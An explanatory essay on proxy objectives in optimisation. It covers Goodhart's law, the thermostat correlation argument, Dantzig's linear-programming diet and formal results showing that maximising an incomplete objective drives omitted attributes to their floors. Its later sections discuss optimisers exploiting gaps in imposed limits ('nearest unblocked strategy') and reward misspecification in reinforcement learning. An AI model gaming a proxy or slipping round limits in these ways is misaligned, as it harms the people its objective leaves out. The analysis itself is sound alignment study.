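# Proxy objectives in feedback-controlled optimisation: how revenue and confounded metrics can turn systems against the people they affect

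## Objectives, measurements and feedback loops

An optimising system adjusts something it controls, such as a price, a dose or the order of posts in a feed, to make a number as large or as small as possible. The operator, the person or organisation that runs the system, chooses this number, which is called the objective function. The affected parties, everyone whose life the system changes, often have no say in the choice, as with patients whose hospital uses such software or tenants whose rent it sets. The outcomes that matter to them are usually hard to measure, so operators tend to optimise a measurable substitute, called a proxy objective, as when a school that wants its pupils to learn optimises test scores.

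The substitution often does little harm. To understand how it can go wrong, we need to know where the system uses the number. Two old techniques, linear programming and feedback control, show most of this.

### Linear programs

A linear program is a problem of maximising or minimising a weighted sum subject to linear limits. Suppose that a clinic has to fill a day with check-ups and long consultations. A check-up takes 10 minutes of the doctor's time and 10 of the nurse's. A long consultation takes 30 of the doctor's and 10 of the nurse's. The doctor has 480 minutes, the nurse has 240, and the clinic earns £40 for a check-up and £60 for a consultation. With x check-ups and y consultations, the program is:

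maximise 40x + 60y
subject to 10x + 30y ≤ 480, 10x + 10y ≤ 240, and neither x nor y below zero.

On a graph, the combinations that respect the limits fill a four-sided area. Total fees rise steadily, fall steadily or stay level along any straight line through that area, so no point partway along a line beats both ends, and at least one corner gives the highest possible total. The corners are no appointments, 24 check-ups alone (£960), 16 consultations alone (£960), and 12 of each (£1,200), so the clinic should book 12 of each.

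Each limit also has a shadow price, which is how much the best achievable objective would improve if the limit were one unit looser. With an extra hour of the nurse's time, the best plan becomes 21 check-ups and 9 consultations, worth £1,380, so a minute of the nurse's time has a shadow price of £3. The same calculation for the doctor gives £1 a minute.

A solution at a corner can stay the same as prices change, then jump suddenly. The clinic could raise its check-up fee from £40 to £59 without changing the best plan. Above £60, the plan jumps to 24 check-ups and no consultations, and the doctor sits idle for half the day. The program has no term for the patients who needed the half-hour consultations. The clinic could protect them by adding another limit, say at least six consultations a day, and the shadow price would then give the cost of that protection. With check-ups at £70, each required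 consultation costs the clinic £10 in lost fees.

### PID controllers

In a feedback loop, a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to choose the next action. An optimisation problem that is solved only once takes no account of what happens afterwards. In *When causation does not imply correlation*, Kennaway (2015) reserves the term "control system" for devices that draw on a source of energy to hold some measurable property near a set value, whatever else acts on it, which excludes a nail that stops something from moving.

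The PID controller, named for its proportional, integral and derivative terms, is the textbook design. It sets its output u by the rule

u = Kp·e + Ki·∫e dt + Kd·de/dt

where e, the error, is the gap between the setpoint (the value that the controller tries to hold) and the measured value, and the K's are constants that an engineer tunes. Take an electric heater with a setpoint of 20 °C. The proportional term, Kp·e, reacts to the present error: with Kp at half a kilowatt per degree, a room at 16 °C gets 2 kilowatts. On its own this leaves the room too cold. If it takes 1 kilowatt to hold the room at 18 °C against the weather, the controller supplies exactly 1 kilowatt when the room is two degrees short, and there the temperature stays. The integral term, Ki·∫e dt, adds up the error over time, so that a small shortfall, if it persists, keeps raising the heat until the shortfall has gone. The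 derivative term, Kd·de/dt, responds to how fast the error is changing. When the room warms quickly the error is shrinking, the term turns negative, and the heater eases off before the temperature overshoots.

Delay limits how strongly a controller can respond without making the loop unstable. For a simple integral controller whose action takes a time λ to have its effect, Kennaway puts the maximum stable gain (the strength of the response) at about 1/λ.

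Pricing engines and feed rankers combine optimisation with feedback. They choose the best action under some objective, record how people respond, use those responses to re-estimate the weights, and choose again.

### Where a proxy can enter

A proxy can enter such a system at several points. The most obvious is the weights of the objective. The clinic's fees stood in for the worth of an appointment and determined the whole plan. The measured variable is easier to overlook. A thermostat in a hallway can hold the hallway at 20 °C with zero error while the bedroom may be freezing. A proxy can also enter through the setpoint. If a landlord who pays for the fuel has fixed the dial at 15 °C, tenants will be cold even with a perfect sensor and exact control.

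Operators also refit their systems on past data that those systems have already shaped. If the clinic offered no long consultations last year, its booking records contain no evidence of demand for them, and a program refitted on those records will continue to offer none. A bigger dataset does not solve this problem.

### The thermostat argument

A metric is confounded when it is also affected by things other than the outcome it stands for, including the system's own past actions. The standard illustration is named after the economist Milton Friedman. *Milton Friedman's Thermostat Analogy* (2019) gives a version by another economist, Nick Rowe, in which a house has a reasonably good thermostat. The boiler burns more fuel on cold days, so fuel use and outdoor temperature are negatively correlated. The indoor temperature hardly moves, so it correlates with neither. An observer who knew nothing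 about heating would conclude that fuel does not warm the house and that the weather does not cool it. If the observer then shut off the boiler to save money, the house would go cold. The American Prospect quotes another version by Rowe, in which a passenger in a car sees the pedal and the road go up and down while the driver tries to keep a constant speed.

Friedman (2003), in *The Fed's Thermostat*, compared American inflation after the mid-1980s to the temperature of a room that had finally been fitted with a thermostat. The essay does not make the argument about correlation, but its figures fit that argument. From 1988 to 1997, as each dollar changed hands more and more often, the Federal Reserve held growth in the money supply to 3.2 per cent a year. When that trend reversed, it let growth rise to 7.5 per cent. Inflation stayed low and fairly steady throughout. Anyone who compared only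 money growth and inflation would have seen money growth more than double with no apparent effect on inflation. Friedman, who held that money drives prices, took the same figures as evidence that the Federal Reserve was controlling inflation well.

Kennaway measured the effect in a simulation. An integral controller added its output to a randomly drifting disturbance, and the controlled variable was their sum. Over 1,000 simulated seconds, the output had a correlation of −0.999 with the disturbance, although the disturbance affected the controller only through the controlled variable. The output had a correlation of 0.002 with the controlled variable, even though it acted on that variable directly. A longer run would not have changed this, because good control produces a correlation near zero between the two.

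An analyst can sometimes get round the problem. Shalizi (2021), in *Regression, Thermostats, Causal Inference*, writes the house as a pair of equations, with X for the outdoor temperature, Y for the indoor temperature and C for the amount of cooling (negative when the system heats):

C = a + bX + ε₁
Y = X − C + ε₂

The ε's are random errors, and ε₁ includes imprecision in measuring the temperature and setting the dial. To keep the house at y₀ on average whatever the weather, the householder needs b = 1 and a = −y₀. Substituting these values gives Y = y₀ − ε₁ + ε₂, which does not depend on the outdoor temperature. Yet a regression of Y on X and C together recovers the true effects, +1 and −1, as long as ε₁ is not always zero. The analyst can learn about the heating only from the controller's errors, so more accurate control leaves less information to learn from.

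The analyst must also measure nearly all of the outside influences. In Kennaway's simulation, the output plus the disturbance necessarily correlates perfectly with the controlled variable. When about a tenth of the disturbance's variance went unmeasured, the correlation fell to 0.13. The analyst can instead run an experiment, setting the heating at random for a week and watching the thermometer. That works, but it leaves the occupants cold some of the time.

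### Goodhart's remark

Central bankers had a version of this problem in the 1970s. Economists at the Bank of England used incomes, prices and interest rates to predict how much money people and firms would hold, and they thought their equations were good enough to guide policy. In 1971, as part of the Competition and Credit Control reform, the authorities abolished their ceilings on bank lending, and the big banks gave up the cartel that had fixed their interest rates. Hacche tested the equations against later data in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*. The equation for M3, a broad measure of money that includes interest-bearing deposits, had fitted the years 1963 to 1971 quite well. Over the next ten quarters it underpredicted growth nine times, eight of them by more than twice the equation's standard error. The equation for M1, a narrower measure, had errors that large in only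 two quarters.

Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank who had helped to estimate the earlier equations, later attributed the break to the spread between the rates at which banks lent and the rates they paid on deposits (Goodhart 2014, *Competition and Credit Control*). The cartel had kept that spread constant throughout the period the data covered, so the data could not show its effect. Once the banks competed, the spread narrowed and at times turned negative, so that customers could profit by borrowing from a bank and depositing the money again. In one half-year of 1973 M3 grew at an annual rate of almost 30 per cent. Goodhart judged much of the increase artificial and of little significance for the real economy, though there was a real boom as well.

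Goodhart first stated his law at a Reserve Bank of Australia conference in Sydney in 1975, when he said that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". A first-person account, evidently Goodhart's own, which a blog reposted as *Goodhart's law* (2018), calls this a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, quotes a more careful statement from Goodhart, that relationships found in past data depended on the policy of the time, so they may not survive a change of policy.

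The British episode is good evidence for the careful statement. It is weaker evidence for the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's better-known slogan, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", since a banking reform did more to make the equation inaccurate than any attempt to hit an M3 figure. Comparisons between countries bear on the slogan more directly. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics* (1986), a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, reports a study by Andersen of several developed economies. In each, the measure of money that the authorities targeted behaved differently from the measures they did not target.

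### Four ways for a metric and a goal to part

People now use "Goodhart's law" for several different failures. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, sort them into four mechanisms that break the link between a goal G and the metric M that an operator uses in its place.

The regressional mechanism requires only noise. If M = G + noise, selecting the highest scorers means selecting partly for luck. If ability and luck both follow bell curves with equal variance, luck accounts on average for half of a top candidate's lead over the average score. Every imperfect metric has this problem, but the effect is mild. A higher score still means a higher expected G, so the operator gets a lower G than the scores suggested but still does better than by choosing blindly.

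In the extremal mechanism, selection pushes the system into conditions where the proxy no longer tracks the goal. A wind gauge may read too low in winds beyond its design limit, so a rule fitted in ordinary weather to predict storm damage from its readings will fail in the worst storms, when people most need it.

The problem begins when the operator acts to change the metric. In Steele's example, sales of wedding rings may well predict births a year or so later, but a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would achieve very little, because couples can marry and have children without rings.

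The adversarial mechanism involves other people with their own goals. In a story about colonial India that Manheim and Garrabrant treat as doubtful, the British authorities paid a reward for dead cobras, and some people bred cobras to collect it.

In practice, these mechanisms occur together. The borrowers who inflated M3 in 1973 wanted to earn interest, not to mislead the Bank of England, but they made the statistic meaningless as a side effect.

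Cobra breeding is also a different kind of problem from picking a candidate that scored well by luck, because in the story the reward left the country with more snakes than before. Yohan John and colleagues (2023) grouped a wide range of such problems under the term "proxy failure". In its strict sense, the term means that pushing the proxy further makes the outcome that matters worse. Whether that happens depends largely on what the objective leaves out and whether those things compete with it for the same resources.

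### Whose goal

Manheim and Garrabrant define the whole family by the goal the optimiser intends, so the failures they describe are failures to achieve what the operator wanted. But a system can also achieve everything its operator wants while harming other people. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, distinguish direct alignment from social alignment. An AI system is directly aligned when it pursues goals consistent with those of its operator, regardless of its effects on anyone else. It is socially aligned when its goals are consistent with those of society, taking into account the welfare of everyone it affects. Both definitions also apply to a pricing formula or a thermostat.

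Korinek and Balwit's example of a direct failure is Ted, who builds software to screen job applicants and leaves race out of the data to avoid bias. The software picks up names, addresses and schools that correlate with race, and its choices are biased anyway. Their example of a social failure is Mark, whose recommendation system maximises engagement on a social network. When he learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, he carries on. Elsewhere they retell Mark's story so that the polarisation dismays him, which makes the failure a direct one. The software and its effects are the same in both versions, so an outsider could not tell which kind of failure it was from the code and data alone and would also need to know what the operator wanted.

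Ted and the unrepentant Mark may need different remedies. Ted needs better data and better tests, and he has good reason to pay for them. Mark has no technical problem to solve. He has produced an externality, an effect on people who neither agreed to it nor received compensation, and Korinek and Balwit look to social norms, laws and markets to change his incentives. They want somebody to weigh externalities, but do not ask for them to be eliminated. No general procedure turns the conflicting preferences of many people into one consistent ranking, so they count a system as socially misaligned only when it contradicts preferences that people broadly share. That standard works well on questions of saving lives or discrimination against minorities, but gives much less guidance on what a fair price would be.

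Revenue and welfare diverge most clearly in pricing. Suppose that one customer would pay up to £100 for a service and another up to £40, and that serving them costs the seller nothing extra. At a price of £40, the seller serves both and takes £80. At £100, the seller serves only the first and takes £100. The higher price brings in more money but reduces the total value of the service to the customers who receive it from £140 to £100. Revenue therefore ranks the two prices in the wrong order as a proxy for welfare. It may still be exactly what the firm wants to maximise, in which case better measurement would not lead the firm to serve the second customer.

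The same goes for the clinic. If a charity runs it and used fees as a rough guide to what patients need, losing the long consultations is a mistake the charity would want to correct. If the owner wanted the fees, the program has worked as intended, and any pressure to change it will have to come from patients, insurers or the law.

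## A diet chosen by linear programming

In the early 1950s George Dantzig, the mathematician who devised the standard method of solving linear programs, used one to plan his own meals. He was both the operator and the person on the diet, so there was no conflict of interest, and everything that went wrong came from the program's objective, constraints or data.

### The cheapest adequate diet

The program's predecessor was *The Cost of Subsistence* (Stigler, 1945), in which the economist George Stigler looked for the cheapest diet that supplied enough calories, protein, minerals and vitamins. He used recommended amounts of nine nutrients and government price data for 77 foods. In a linear program for this problem, the unknowns are the quantities of the 77 foods, the objective is to minimise their total cost, and the constraints are the minimum amounts of each nutrient. Stigler knew of no exact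 way to solve such a problem, so he used trial and error and some clever elimination to reach a diet that cost $39.93 a year at 1939 prices: 370 lb of wheat flour, 285 lb of dried navy beans, 111 lb of cabbage, 23 lb of spinach and 57 cans of evaporated milk.

Two years later Dantzig proposed the simplex method, which moves from corner to corner of the permitted region until no neighbouring corner is better. Stigler's problem became its first large test. Dantzig (1990), in *The Diet Problem*, recalls that nine clerks with desk calculators took about 120 person-days to arrive at a cost of $39.69, 24 cents below Stigler's figure.

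Such diets are monotonous for a mathematical reason. With two unknowns, as in the clinic's program, a corner is a point where two limits meet. With 77 unknowns, 77 limits must meet. Only nine of the limits in Stigler's problem concern nutrients, so at least 68 of those that meet at a corner must be limits that stop the quantity of a food from going below zero. Those foods are left out of the diet, so the best diet never needs more than nine foods, however many are on the list.

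Stigler worked out the diet to find what nutrition alone would cost, not for anyone to eat. He deliberately left out taste, variety and custom. The low-cost diets that professional dietitians recommended allowed for these, and so cost two or three times as much. Conversable Economist's *When George Dantzig Optimized His Personal Diet Problem* (2025) quotes his warning that "no one recommends these diets for anyone, let alone everyone". The $39.69 is a sound measurement of minimum cost, and becomes a proxy objective only when somebody proposes that people actually eat the diet.

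### What the computer told Dantzig to eat

Dantzig proposed to follow the diet his own model chose. He had moved to the RAND Corporation, a research institute in California, and his doctor had told him to lose weight. His colleague Ray Fulkerson thought the plan was crazy, and told him that they solved models "for others to follow, not for ourselves". Dantzig capped his intake at 1,500 calories a day and dropped cost from the objective, since he wasn't trying to save money. He reasoned that the trouble with diets was hunger, so he decided to maximise the feeling of being full. Food tables don't list that feeling. After much thought, he used the weight of each food minus the weight of its water instead. He punched data on more than 500 foods into cards and fed them into RAND's IBM 701 computer.

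Dantzig had promised his wife, Anne, that she could cook whatever the computer chose. The first menu was odd but conceivable, except that it included 500 gallons of vinegar. His data source classed vinegar as a weak acid with no water in it, so the full amount counted towards how filling the diet was. The source must also have listed almost no calories for vinegar, since 500 gallons would fit under the calorie limit only at three calories a gallon or less. Dantzig decided that vinegar was not a food and took it off the list.

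The next day's menu included 200 bouillon cubes. Dantzig stirred four into a cup of hot water to see how many he could manage at breakfast, and had to spit out the brine. He called his doctor to ask why the nutritional requirements set no limit on salt. The doctor said they didn't need one, because most people had enough sense not to eat too much. Dantzig capped the cubes at three a day, which he describes as the origin of upper bounds on variables in linear programming.

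The next menu included two pounds of bran a day. Anne doubted that he would make it to the hospital if he ate that much, and limited him to a couple of cupfuls of finely milled bran. With that limit in the program, the following menu was almost identical, except that two pounds of blackstrap molasses replaced the bran. Anne then ended the experiment. She had found some good ideas in the menus, and she put him on a diet of her own. He lost 22 pounds.

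These failures had different causes. The vinegar was a data error. A table of 500 foods will contain many errors, and a person planning meals by hand would probably never run into this one. A program that searches the whole table for the most dry weight per calorie selects the entries that err in that direction, much as selecting the highest scorers means selecting partly for luck. This can happen even with careful data, because foods themselves vary. Dantzig notes that the vitamin C in 100 grams of apple can vary from 2.0 to 20.8 units depending on the variety.

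Correct data would not have fixed the bouillon problem. The people who drew up the nutritional requirements could leave out a limit on salt because eaters' own taste would stop them from having too much, but the program had no substitute for taste. Dry weight may be a fair guide to how full someone feels after an ordinary meal, but nobody had checked whether this held at two pounds of bran, where fullness is no longer the main concern.

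### A program with two foods

A program small enough to solve by hand behaves in the same way. Suppose that a serving of food A has 100 grams of dry weight and 300 calories. Food B is really all water, but the table wrongly gives it 40 grams of dry weight, along with 10 calories. With a servings of A and b of B, the program is:

maximise 100a + 40b
subject to 300a + 10b ≤ 1,500, and neither a nor b below zero.

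Per calorie, A provides a third of a gram of dry weight and B appears to provide four grams. The best plan therefore allocates every calorie to B (a = 0, b = 150), for a total of 6,000, so the dieter gets 150 servings of water and no food.

If we cap B at three servings, as Dantzig did with the bouillon, those three use 30 calories and leave 1,470 for A, so a = 4.9 and the total is 490 + 120 = 610. The 120 is fictitious, so the true dry weight is 490 grams, against the 500 that the dieter would have had from five servings of A alone. The cap reduces the loss from total to 2 per cent, but it also makes the menu look sensible, which removes the absurdity that would have led somebody to check the table.

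The shadow price of the cap is the gain from raising it by one serving. A fourth serving of B would add 40 grams to the objective, but its 10 calories would displace a thirtieth of a serving of A, or about 3.3 grams. The net gain is about 36.7 grams. One more calorie in the daily allowance would add a third of a gram, so raising the cap by one serving adds as much as 110 extra calories would. Each further serving of B brings the same gain until B uses all the calories and the total rises from 610 back to 6,000.

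This number can be read as how much the objective improves each time B gets past the cap, whether through a typing error, a second entry for the same food under another name, or an operator who judges the program by its score and decides that three was too strict. The program cannot change a limit itself, but it will use any gap left in one.

A cap can have a low shadow price because it no longer protects anything. Suppose a food C is added, with no cap, and is listed at 38 grams and 10 calories per serving. The best plan is now three servings of B, 147 of C and none of A, for a total of 5,706 grams. Another serving of B would only replace one of C, so the shadow price of B's cap has dropped from 36.7 to 2. Roughly the same thing happened when molasses replaced bran.

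Shadow prices also hold only over a limited range. NEOS Guide's *The Diet Problem*, a teaching page, finds the cheapest menu of corn, milk and bread that meets a calorie and a vitamin requirement, with each food capped at ten servings. The menu costs $3.15, and the caps on milk and bread have shadow prices of 7.3 and 11.3 cents. Raising both caps to 11 saves about 16 cents, less than the 18.6 cents expected from the shadow prices, because milk and bread replace all the corn before the extra allowance is used up.

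### Correcting the diet with more limits

Substitutes as close as bran and molasses are common in food tables. In *The Diet Problem Revisited*, Smith (1961) wrote a slimming program of the opposite design, which minimised calories subject to eight nutritional requirements. The solution was a daily diet of 14 ounces of haddock, 40 lettuce leaves, 1.4 cups of cooked turnip tops and a little under half a cup of wheat germ, for 349.06 calories. The second-best diet had cabbage instead of wheat germ and about 26 more lettuce leaves, for 349.28 calories. Banning wheat germ would therefore have produced a menu just as bad, with less than a quarter of a calorie more.

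Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on AI safety, generalises the pattern. When a designer blocks an optimiser's top-rated option, the next best is often the most similar option that the block misses. According to the article, this can be expected wherever the designer cannot describe everything of value in the outcome and the options are too many and varied to list. The problem does not arise in noughts and crosses, where anyone can inspect every square and confirm that none is a disguised version of the centre. In a comment below the article, the AI researcher Paul Christiano largely accepts the reasoning but doubts that it describes a real danger, because maximising something while ruling out bad solutions one at a time looks too hopeless for sensible people to attempt.

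Dantzig tried this, and so have others, with more success than Christiano's remark suggests. Locks (1980), in *The "Stigler Gap"*, priced 392 foods in Stillwater, Oklahoma, supermarkets and looked for the cheapest monthly diet for a moderately active man. The first version set upper and lower limits for nearly all of 11 nutrients and allowed each food at most 90 times a month, or once a meal. The resulting diet had 20 foods and cost $15.55. It included white sugar and brown sugar at every meal, and chocolate snaps and vanilla wafers at nearly every meal, because sugar is a cheap way to meet the calorie minimum.

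For the second version, Locks gave each food its own cap, based on how many meals dietitians would leave between servings, and added 12 rules, such as at least 60 servings of meat or fish and one serving of milk with each bowl of cereal. This diet cost $34.51, and two nutrition consultants thought it relatively good. It had 68 foods, 56 of them at their caps. The menu contained exactly 60 servings of meat, the fewest allowed, and 90 of margarine, the most allowed. Almost all of its variety came from the limits, because once a food reached its cap, the rest of the diet had to come from other foods. Most of what made the diet edible therefore came from numbers that dietitians had supplied, and the objective did little beyond minimising the cost within those limits.

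That approach can work for food, where the list is long but finite and people have centuries of experience of what goes with what. Wallingford and Masters (2025) point out that early diet programs often had only lower limits on a few nutrients and so chose a few foods in extreme quantities, whereas later research supplied upper limits as well and led to more varied and palatable results. Still, according to INFORMS's *Updated Study Shows Baseline Annual Diet Costs Less for Women Than Men* (2000), diet programs are of little use as menus for people to follow literally but of great value in mixing feed for chickens and cattle. A farmer buying feed wants cheap nutrients, which is close to what the program delivers, and the animals' preferences count for less than a person's would.

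### Whether the history is reassuring

The diet has since become evidence in an argument about AI. Christiano's essay *What failure looks like* warns that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a slow catastrophe as measurable goals displace those that can't be measured. Grue_Slinky, a pseudonymous author on the forum LessWrong, responded at the end of the 2010s with *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, which uses Dantzig's diet as a counterexample. Dantzig applied a powerful new method to a problem it did not suit, noticed within days, and stopped. Grue_Slinky argues that this is how people usually treat new techniques. They try them on everything, soon find out where they fail, and keep them for the problems they solve, with little large-scale harm. Computers, for example, did not make people forget about love or justice,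 even though nobody could write equations for them.

The argument has some force, and the diet supports it better than Grue_Slinky's telling does, because the discarded menus gave Anne ideas for a diet that worked. But such a history can include only failures that someone noticed. It would omit, for example, a program that recommended slightly too much salt for thirty years without anyone noticing.

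A commenter on the post replied that Dantzig's program only made recommendations, so he could explore the method with almost no risk because he could reject any menu he read. A system that acts on its own may do something unexpected before anyone has checked, and its designers may have to let it act to find out how it behaves. Its mistakes are also likely to be subtler than 500 gallons of vinegar. The reply seems right about what made the diet safe, but it concerns how people deploy a system more than how the system works, since the same linear program would have bought the vinegar if it had placed grocery orders that no one reviewed.

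Checking also has limits, because some harms are slow to appear. Dantzig got his feedback from a sip of bouillon, but John Wentworth's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* gives the example of leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly and whose harm would have shown up only in a large-scale test lasting decades.

People who notice that a system is producing bad results do not always stop using it. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) imagines a police chief who realises that software chosen to bring down reported crime is producing biased results. The chief keeps the software because reported crime might rise without it, which would damage the chief's career. Dantzig had no such reason to continue, and he would have had to eat the results himself. Fulkerson objected that this is unusual. The Army had commissioned an earlier version of the diet problem to find a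 cheap diet for its soldiers. A soldier would have noticed the brine as quickly as Dantzig did, but could not have changed the program.

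## When maximising an incomplete objective makes things worse

Dantzig's objective left out taste, and the computer's menus were inedible. Many incomplete objectives do less damage, and some do good. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (*Consequences of Misaligned AI*, 2021) looked for the conditions under which leaving something out of the objective always makes things worse.

### Attributes, a limited resource and a proxy

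In their model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each attribute that a person cares about. Utility, the overall value of the state to that person, rises with every attribute. But increasing any attribute uses up more of some limited resource, such as money or attention, so not every state is feasible. Each attribute also has a floor, the lowest value it can take.

The person cannot change the world directly, so they give the job to a machine, with a proxy objective that depends on only some of the attributes. The machine then moves through feasible states, by a route the model does not specify, until the proxy is as high as it can go.

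Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if this process settles, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its floor. Suppose the process settled with one of these attributes above its floor. The machine could lower that attribute slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. The proxy would rise, so it could not have been at its maximum. The argument works for any optimisation method, as long as the attributes compete for the same resource.

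Neth (2026) points out in *Against Proxy Optimization* that the proof does not use the assumption that people value what the proxy measures. Suppose a person cares only about x, and the machine maximises y because the two have usually risen together. If x and y draw on the same resource, the machine will drive x to its minimum, which is one way a correlation can disappear once somebody relies on it.

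The result is not stated in terms of utility. A person may be better off overall with an attribute at its floor, depending on how low the floor is and how much they gain elsewhere.

### A feed with four attributes

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a site that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue (A), the quality of users' engagement (B), the diversity of the content (C) and the well-being of the community (D). Utility is A + B + C + D. Users have limited attention and the screen has limited space, which the model represents by the rule

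A² + B² + C² + D² ≤ 100.

Because the attributes are squared, each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the resource than the last. The rule makes sense only if no attribute is negative, since −3 would use as much of the resource as 3, so we set every floor to zero. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are hard, and well-being is extremely hard. The designers choose A + B as the proxy.

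Suppose the feed starts with plenty of diversity and well-being, at (3, 3, 6, 6). Its utility is 18 and it uses 90 of the 100 units available. Suppose also that the machine raises A and B equally, lowers C and D equally, and wastes nothing. It first uses up the spare 10 units, then lowers C and D to raise A and B further.

| A and B (each) | C and D (each) | Proxy | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
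| 3.7 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.4 | 3 | 12.8 | 18.8 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility rises from 18 to 20, the highest feasible total, and then falls to 14.1, even though the proxy improves throughout. As C falls, giving up more of it raises A by less. A small cut in C raises A by the same amount when both are 5, but by only a seventh as much when A is 7 and C is 1. The last step in the table adds 0.14 to the proxy and removes two units of diversity and well-being.

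Suppose the feed starts at (3, 3, 3, 3), with a utility of 12. This uses only 36 units, so the machine can raise A and B to 6.4 each without touching C or D. That state is the fourth row of the table, and from there utility falls as before to 14.1. The machine goes well past the highest utility it reaches along the way, but the feed still ends up better than it started.

### The compactness theorem

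In the general theorem, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition for harm concerns the states that the resource allows, ignoring the floors. For every u, the set of these states with a utility of at least u must be compact, which means that it includes its own boundary and does not go on forever in any direction. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must either require more of the resource than is available or make the world undesirable.

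They prove that this condition is equivalent to the following. For any proxy that omits at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes, any attribute it omits, and any utility level, however low, maximising the proxy will eventually bring utility down to that level or below if the omitted attribute's floor is low enough.

Compactness leads to harm because it guarantees a maximum proxy value among the feasible states with a utility of at least u. If the floor is low enough, the machine can start from a state with that value, lower the omitted attribute further and use the freed resources to raise the proxy above the maximum. A machine that keeps maximising the proxy must eventually stay above that maximum, and from then on utility is below u.

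An example from Neth shows the effect of the floor. A person cares about happiness, x, and beauty, y. Utility is x + y, the resource limit is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, and the proxy is x alone. With the floor for beauty at zero, the machine raises x to about 4.25, which is also the final utility. With the floor at −100, x reaches about 4.32 and utility falls to about −95.7. Compared with the floor at zero, the person gains about 0.07 units of happiness and loses 100 of beauty. An even lower floor would reduce utility further.

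### Why the starting point matters

Neth argues that compactness is both too weak and too strong to explain when proxies do harm. It is too weak because the theorem describes what would happen if some floor were low enough, and actual floors may not be that low. The two versions of the feed have the same utility function, resource limit and proxy, and both satisfy compactness, but only the one that started at 18 ended up worse off. In the other, the floors at zero stopped the machine before the damage outweighed the gains.

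The condition is also too strong, because it excludes every utility function with a lower limit. If utility cannot fall below some value, every state is at or above that value, and the feasible states go on forever in the direction of having less of everything. Yet proxies can do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth replaces x + y in the example with 1/(1 + e^−(x+y)), which always lies between 0 and 1 but ranks every pair of states as before. From (3, 3), the machine still ends in the same corner and the person still prefers the starting point, but compactness no longer holds.

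One of Neth's two other conditions, Minimal Balance, requires that at least one omitted attribute is above its floor in every feasible state with the highest possible utility. The feed satisfies this from either starting point, since its best state has 5 of each attribute. Maximising the proxy puts all the omitted attributes at their floors, so it cannot reach the best state, and here its utility falls short by 20 − 14.1 = 5.9.

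A system can miss the best state and still improve on the present one, so Actual Balance refers to the starting point. It requires that some omitted attribute is above its floor now, and that every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present state. If diversity in the feed (C) is at zero, the best the site can do is share the resource equally among the other three attributes, at about 5.8 each, for a total of 17.3. The first start totals 18, so no gain elsewhere could make up for losing all diversity. The second start totals 12, which is below 17.3. Well-being enters the sums in the same way as diversity, so the second start fails the condition for both attributes.

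If Actual Balance holds, maximising the proxy must eventually leave people worse off than they began, but this can also happen when the condition fails. Starting from (4, 4, 4, 4), where utility is 16, Actual Balance fails because 16 is less than 17.3, yet utility still ends at 14.1. Maximising the proxy removes diversity and well-being together, whereas the condition covers the loss of only one at a time.

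An advantage of Actual Balance is that people need only rank states, not assign numbers to them. It also suggests that a crude proxy is more dangerous where things are already going fairly well. In Neth's example, a university department maximises its number of publications. If its papers now have some significance, even a very large number of insignificant papers may not make up for losing it, whereas a department that produced almost nothing would have less to lose.

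Neth also compares the attributes to parties bargaining over a fixed resource, with the proxy representing only some of them. This fits cases where the operator gets what it wants and other people are worse off. If the proxy leaves out the affected parties, they depend for protection on floors such as a legal minimum or the option of going elsewhere. The rule that the clinic must offer at least six long consultations a day would be such a floor.

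None of these results shows how large an omission must be to cause disaster. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves, in a related model, that however small the error allowed in a proxy, some proxy within that limit is catastrophic. The proof constructs an artificial proxy, though, and most natural proxies that meet a strict standard of accuracy should serve people well.

### Policies as points in a polytope

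The theorems describe where optimisation ends, while Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, studied what happens on the way there. In reinforcement learning, a program learns to choose actions that earn it a numerical reward, and its rule for choosing them is called a policy. Any policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later steps given less weight. Multiplying each of these weighted frequencies by the reward for that action in that situation, then adding up the results, gives the policy's expected total reward.

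This is a weighted sum, like the clinic's fees. The possible lists of frequencies fill a polytope, a flat-sided shape that is the many-dimensional equivalent of the clinic's four-sided area. Finding the best policy is therefore a linear program with the rewards as weights. Each corner of the polytope corresponds to a policy that never chooses at random.

Each reward function points in some direction through the polytope, so the angle between the proxy's direction and the true reward's measures how inaccurate the proxy is. At zero degrees, the two rank all policies identically. Below 90 degrees, a step straight along the proxy's direction also raises the true reward. When the optimisation path reaches a face of the polytope and cannot continue straight, it turns and follows the face in whichever direction raises the proxy fastest, which may lower the true reward.

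The clinic gives a two-dimensional example. Suppose a check-up does patients 40 units of good and a long consultation 60, while the clinic charges £70 for a check-up and £60 for a consultation and maximises its fees. It starts with an empty diary and adds appointments in the direction that raises fees fastest, seven check-ups for every six consultations. The benefit to patients rises until the nurse's time runs out, at about 12.9 check-ups and 11.1 consultations, when it reaches 1,182 units. The clinic then moves along the nurse's limit, replacing consultations with check-ups one for one. Each swap earns it £10 and reduces the benefit to patients by 20 units. It ends at 24 check-ups, with a benefit of 960. If the clinic had charged £59 for a check-up, it would have ended at 12 of each, and the benefit would have risen throughout, to 1,200.

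In larger problems, the path meets many faces. After each turn, the proxy increases less per unit of distance and the true reward is more likely to fall, so heavier optimisation makes drops more likely.

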